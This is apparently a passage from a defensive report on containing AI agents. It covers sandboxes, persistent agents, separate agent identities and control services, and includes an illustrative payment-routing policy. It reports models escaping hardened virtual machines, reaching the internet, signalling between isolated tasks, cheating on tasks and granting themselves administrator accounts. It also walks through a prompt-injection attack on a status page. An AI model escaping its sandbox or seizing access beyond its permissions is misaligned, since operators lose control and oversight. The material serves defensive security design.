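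Cotra is more pessimistic about containment. In *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Sabin (2026) quotes Cotra as calling an exclusive focus on securing test environments a "losing battle". Cotra argues that companies can harden their sandboxes, but agents will be much more capable in six months and will look for the remaining holes if they are still motivated to cheat. Cotra wants research into why models are motivated to cheat, and minimum standards for every developer.

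Later results from OpenAI give this view some support. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how the company had its strongest models attack offline training environments with several layers of isolation. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. OpenAI ran the exercise to strengthen its defenses before resuming training at full scale, but specialists had just rebuilt these systems to guard against such breaches.

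A model's behavior can also change greatly while the sandbox stays the same. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI's models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and harness used in its products. This is encouraging for ordinary users, whose agents normally run with both. The instructions and harness help less against prompt injection, where an attacker supplies competing instructions.

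For most developers, configuration still matters more than Cotra's warning might suggest. They rarely run a thousand agents on impossible hacking tasks, and many haven't yet turned on the sandbox they already have. The warning applies more strongly to companies that run large groups of capable agents for days, because those runs are more likely to reveal any remaining flaw.

### Agents that stay on

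A persistent agent, such as OpenClaw, runs for days or weeks and acts on the messages it receives without someone starting a new session each time. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) calls such agents insecure by default because a single loop combines untrusted input, independent action, extensions and privileged access to the machine.

A page promoting OpenClaw over a rival makes a similar criticism of most other harnesses, in which one long-running process holds the agent loop, the chat connections, the credentials and the shell. Running that process in a virtual machine protects the rest of the computer but leaves the credentials alongside the shell. OpenClaw runs commands in an environment that is separate from its trusted gateway and can be replaced or moved. The page is promotional, but its argument holds for any harness that keeps the shell and credentials in one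 process.

In November 2026, OpenAI described how it runs persistent agents like OpenClaw inside the company. It combines the Codex sandbox and auto-review with trusted control-plane services, a separate identity for the agent, and observability.

Control-plane services are programs that start and stop agents and set their limits, and they are kept outside the agents' reach. The July agents created administrator accounts for themselves on the package server, which shows why this separation matters.

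An agent with its own identity can have fewer permissions than the employee it works for. An administrator can also cut off the agent without locking out the employee, and can distinguish their actions in the logs. Observability means collecting enough logs and measurements to work out what a system is doing while it runs. A persistent agent needs observability more than a coding session does, because often nobody is waiting for the agent's answer.

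### An illustrative policy

Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to consider a year earlier. Many jobs need far less access. The invented policy below shows how the layers fit together in a small case, and its numbers are only examples.

An online shop sends card payments through one provider and keeps a second as a backup. During an outage at the main provider, the shop's operations agent has to change one setting, `payment_route`, from `main` to `backup`. It uses two subagents. The reader reads the main provider's public status page and answers "up", "down" or "unclear". The checker looks at the shop's rate of failed payments and answers "normal", "high" or "unclear".

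An ordinary script could do most of this. The agents are useful for deciding whether a status page's wording, such as "some customers may see delays", describes an outage.

A small control service outside the agents' containers holds the key that can change the setting. The service switches the setting to `backup` only if the harness has recorded "down" from the reader and "high" from the checker in the same run.

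| Layer | Rule | What it stops | What it records | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | No shell. The main agent can start the two subagents and request a value for `payment_route`. | Every other command | Each request and refusal | The agent can't investigate an unexpected fault |
| Sandbox | A new container for each agent and run, with no company files | Access to other data, and changes that last into the next run | Process starts, if the company adds tracing | Usually less than a second of start-up |
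| Network | The reader may send GET requests to one web address. The checker may query one internal service. | Uploads and contact with other hosts | The time, address and size of each request | Someone has to update the rule if the page moves |
| Credentials | The control service uses a key that can change only this setting | Theft of the key, and changes to other settings | Each use, under the agent's own identity | Someone has to maintain the service |
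| Approval | A person decides when the two answers disagree, and approves the return to `main` | Switches based on weak evidence | Who decided, when, and what evidence they saw | A few questions a month, and delays at night |
| Reviewing model | Needed only if the company later adds a shell, to review commands that would leave the sandbox | Many commands outside the task, but not all | Each decision and its reason | A model call per review, and some wrong decisions |
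| Subagents | Two fixed roles, one level, ten model calls and five minutes per run | A growing tree, or a run that never ends | Each subagent's parent, role and budget | The agent can't start extra help |
| Logs | The harness, proxy and control service send entries to a machine that the agents can't reach | Nothing directly | The chain from the run to the change | Storage, and someone's time to read them |

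To satisfy narrowing of authority, the main agent's recorded permissions have to include everything its subagents may do:

- *P*(reader) = {read the status page}
- *P*(checker) = {read the payment error rate}
- *P*(main) = *P*(reader) ∪ *P*(checker) ∪ {request a change of route}

The harness nevertheless gives the main agent no tool for opening the page, so text from the page can reach that agent only as one of three words. The main agent keeps six of the ten model calls and gives two to each subagent.

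If an attacker plants instructions on the status page and the reader obeys them, the reader can answer "down" when the provider is working. The checker will still find a normal error rate, so the service will ask a person. If the attacker waits until payments are failing for some other reason, the shop will switch to its backup provider. The switch may cost the shop some fees, but a person can reverse it. If the main agent malfunctions, the service will refuse any change that the two recorded answers don't support.

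The control service is now the main security concern, as the package server should have been at OpenAI. The control service should have no other functions and accept only a few fixed requests from the containers.

Running costs depend mostly on how often the agent starts. An agent that starts every ten minutes runs 144 times a day and makes up to 1,440 model calls. If a script fetches the page and starts the agent only when the text changes, five changes a day would need at most 50 calls. The larger expense is the engineering time to build and maintain the service, which would be hard to justify for a setting that matters less than payments.

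### What to add first

A developer working alone should probably start with the sandbox and a short list of allowed hosts. The major coding agents include both, though Claude Code users have to turn the sandbox on. The next step is to block sandboxed commands from reading the home folder outside the project, and to keep production keys off the machine.

After that, a reviewing model can handle most requests to go beyond the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with auto-review than with manual approval. A few rules that require approval before a deployment or a destructive database command will catch common accidents. Tool servers often run outside the sandbox, so they need attention too. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) uses a tool server as an example of another program that a user can run within Codex's limits. The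 agent's own transcript and frequent commits are usually enough of a record for one person.

A large organization may not even know which tool servers its employees' agents use, as Elastic discovered. It should start with central settings that employees can't override, a separate identity for each agent that runs unattended, and logs that leave the machine immediately. The central settings should turn on the sandbox and block commands if it fails to start. The next steps are to add an outbound proxy and keep credentials outside the sandbox, which take more work but protect every team at once.

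Before buying more monitoring, the organization should decide who may stop an agent and make clear that this person can do so without proof of harm. It should also practice by starting a harmless agent that starts other agents and runs a few long commands, then timing how long the person on call takes to find and end every process.
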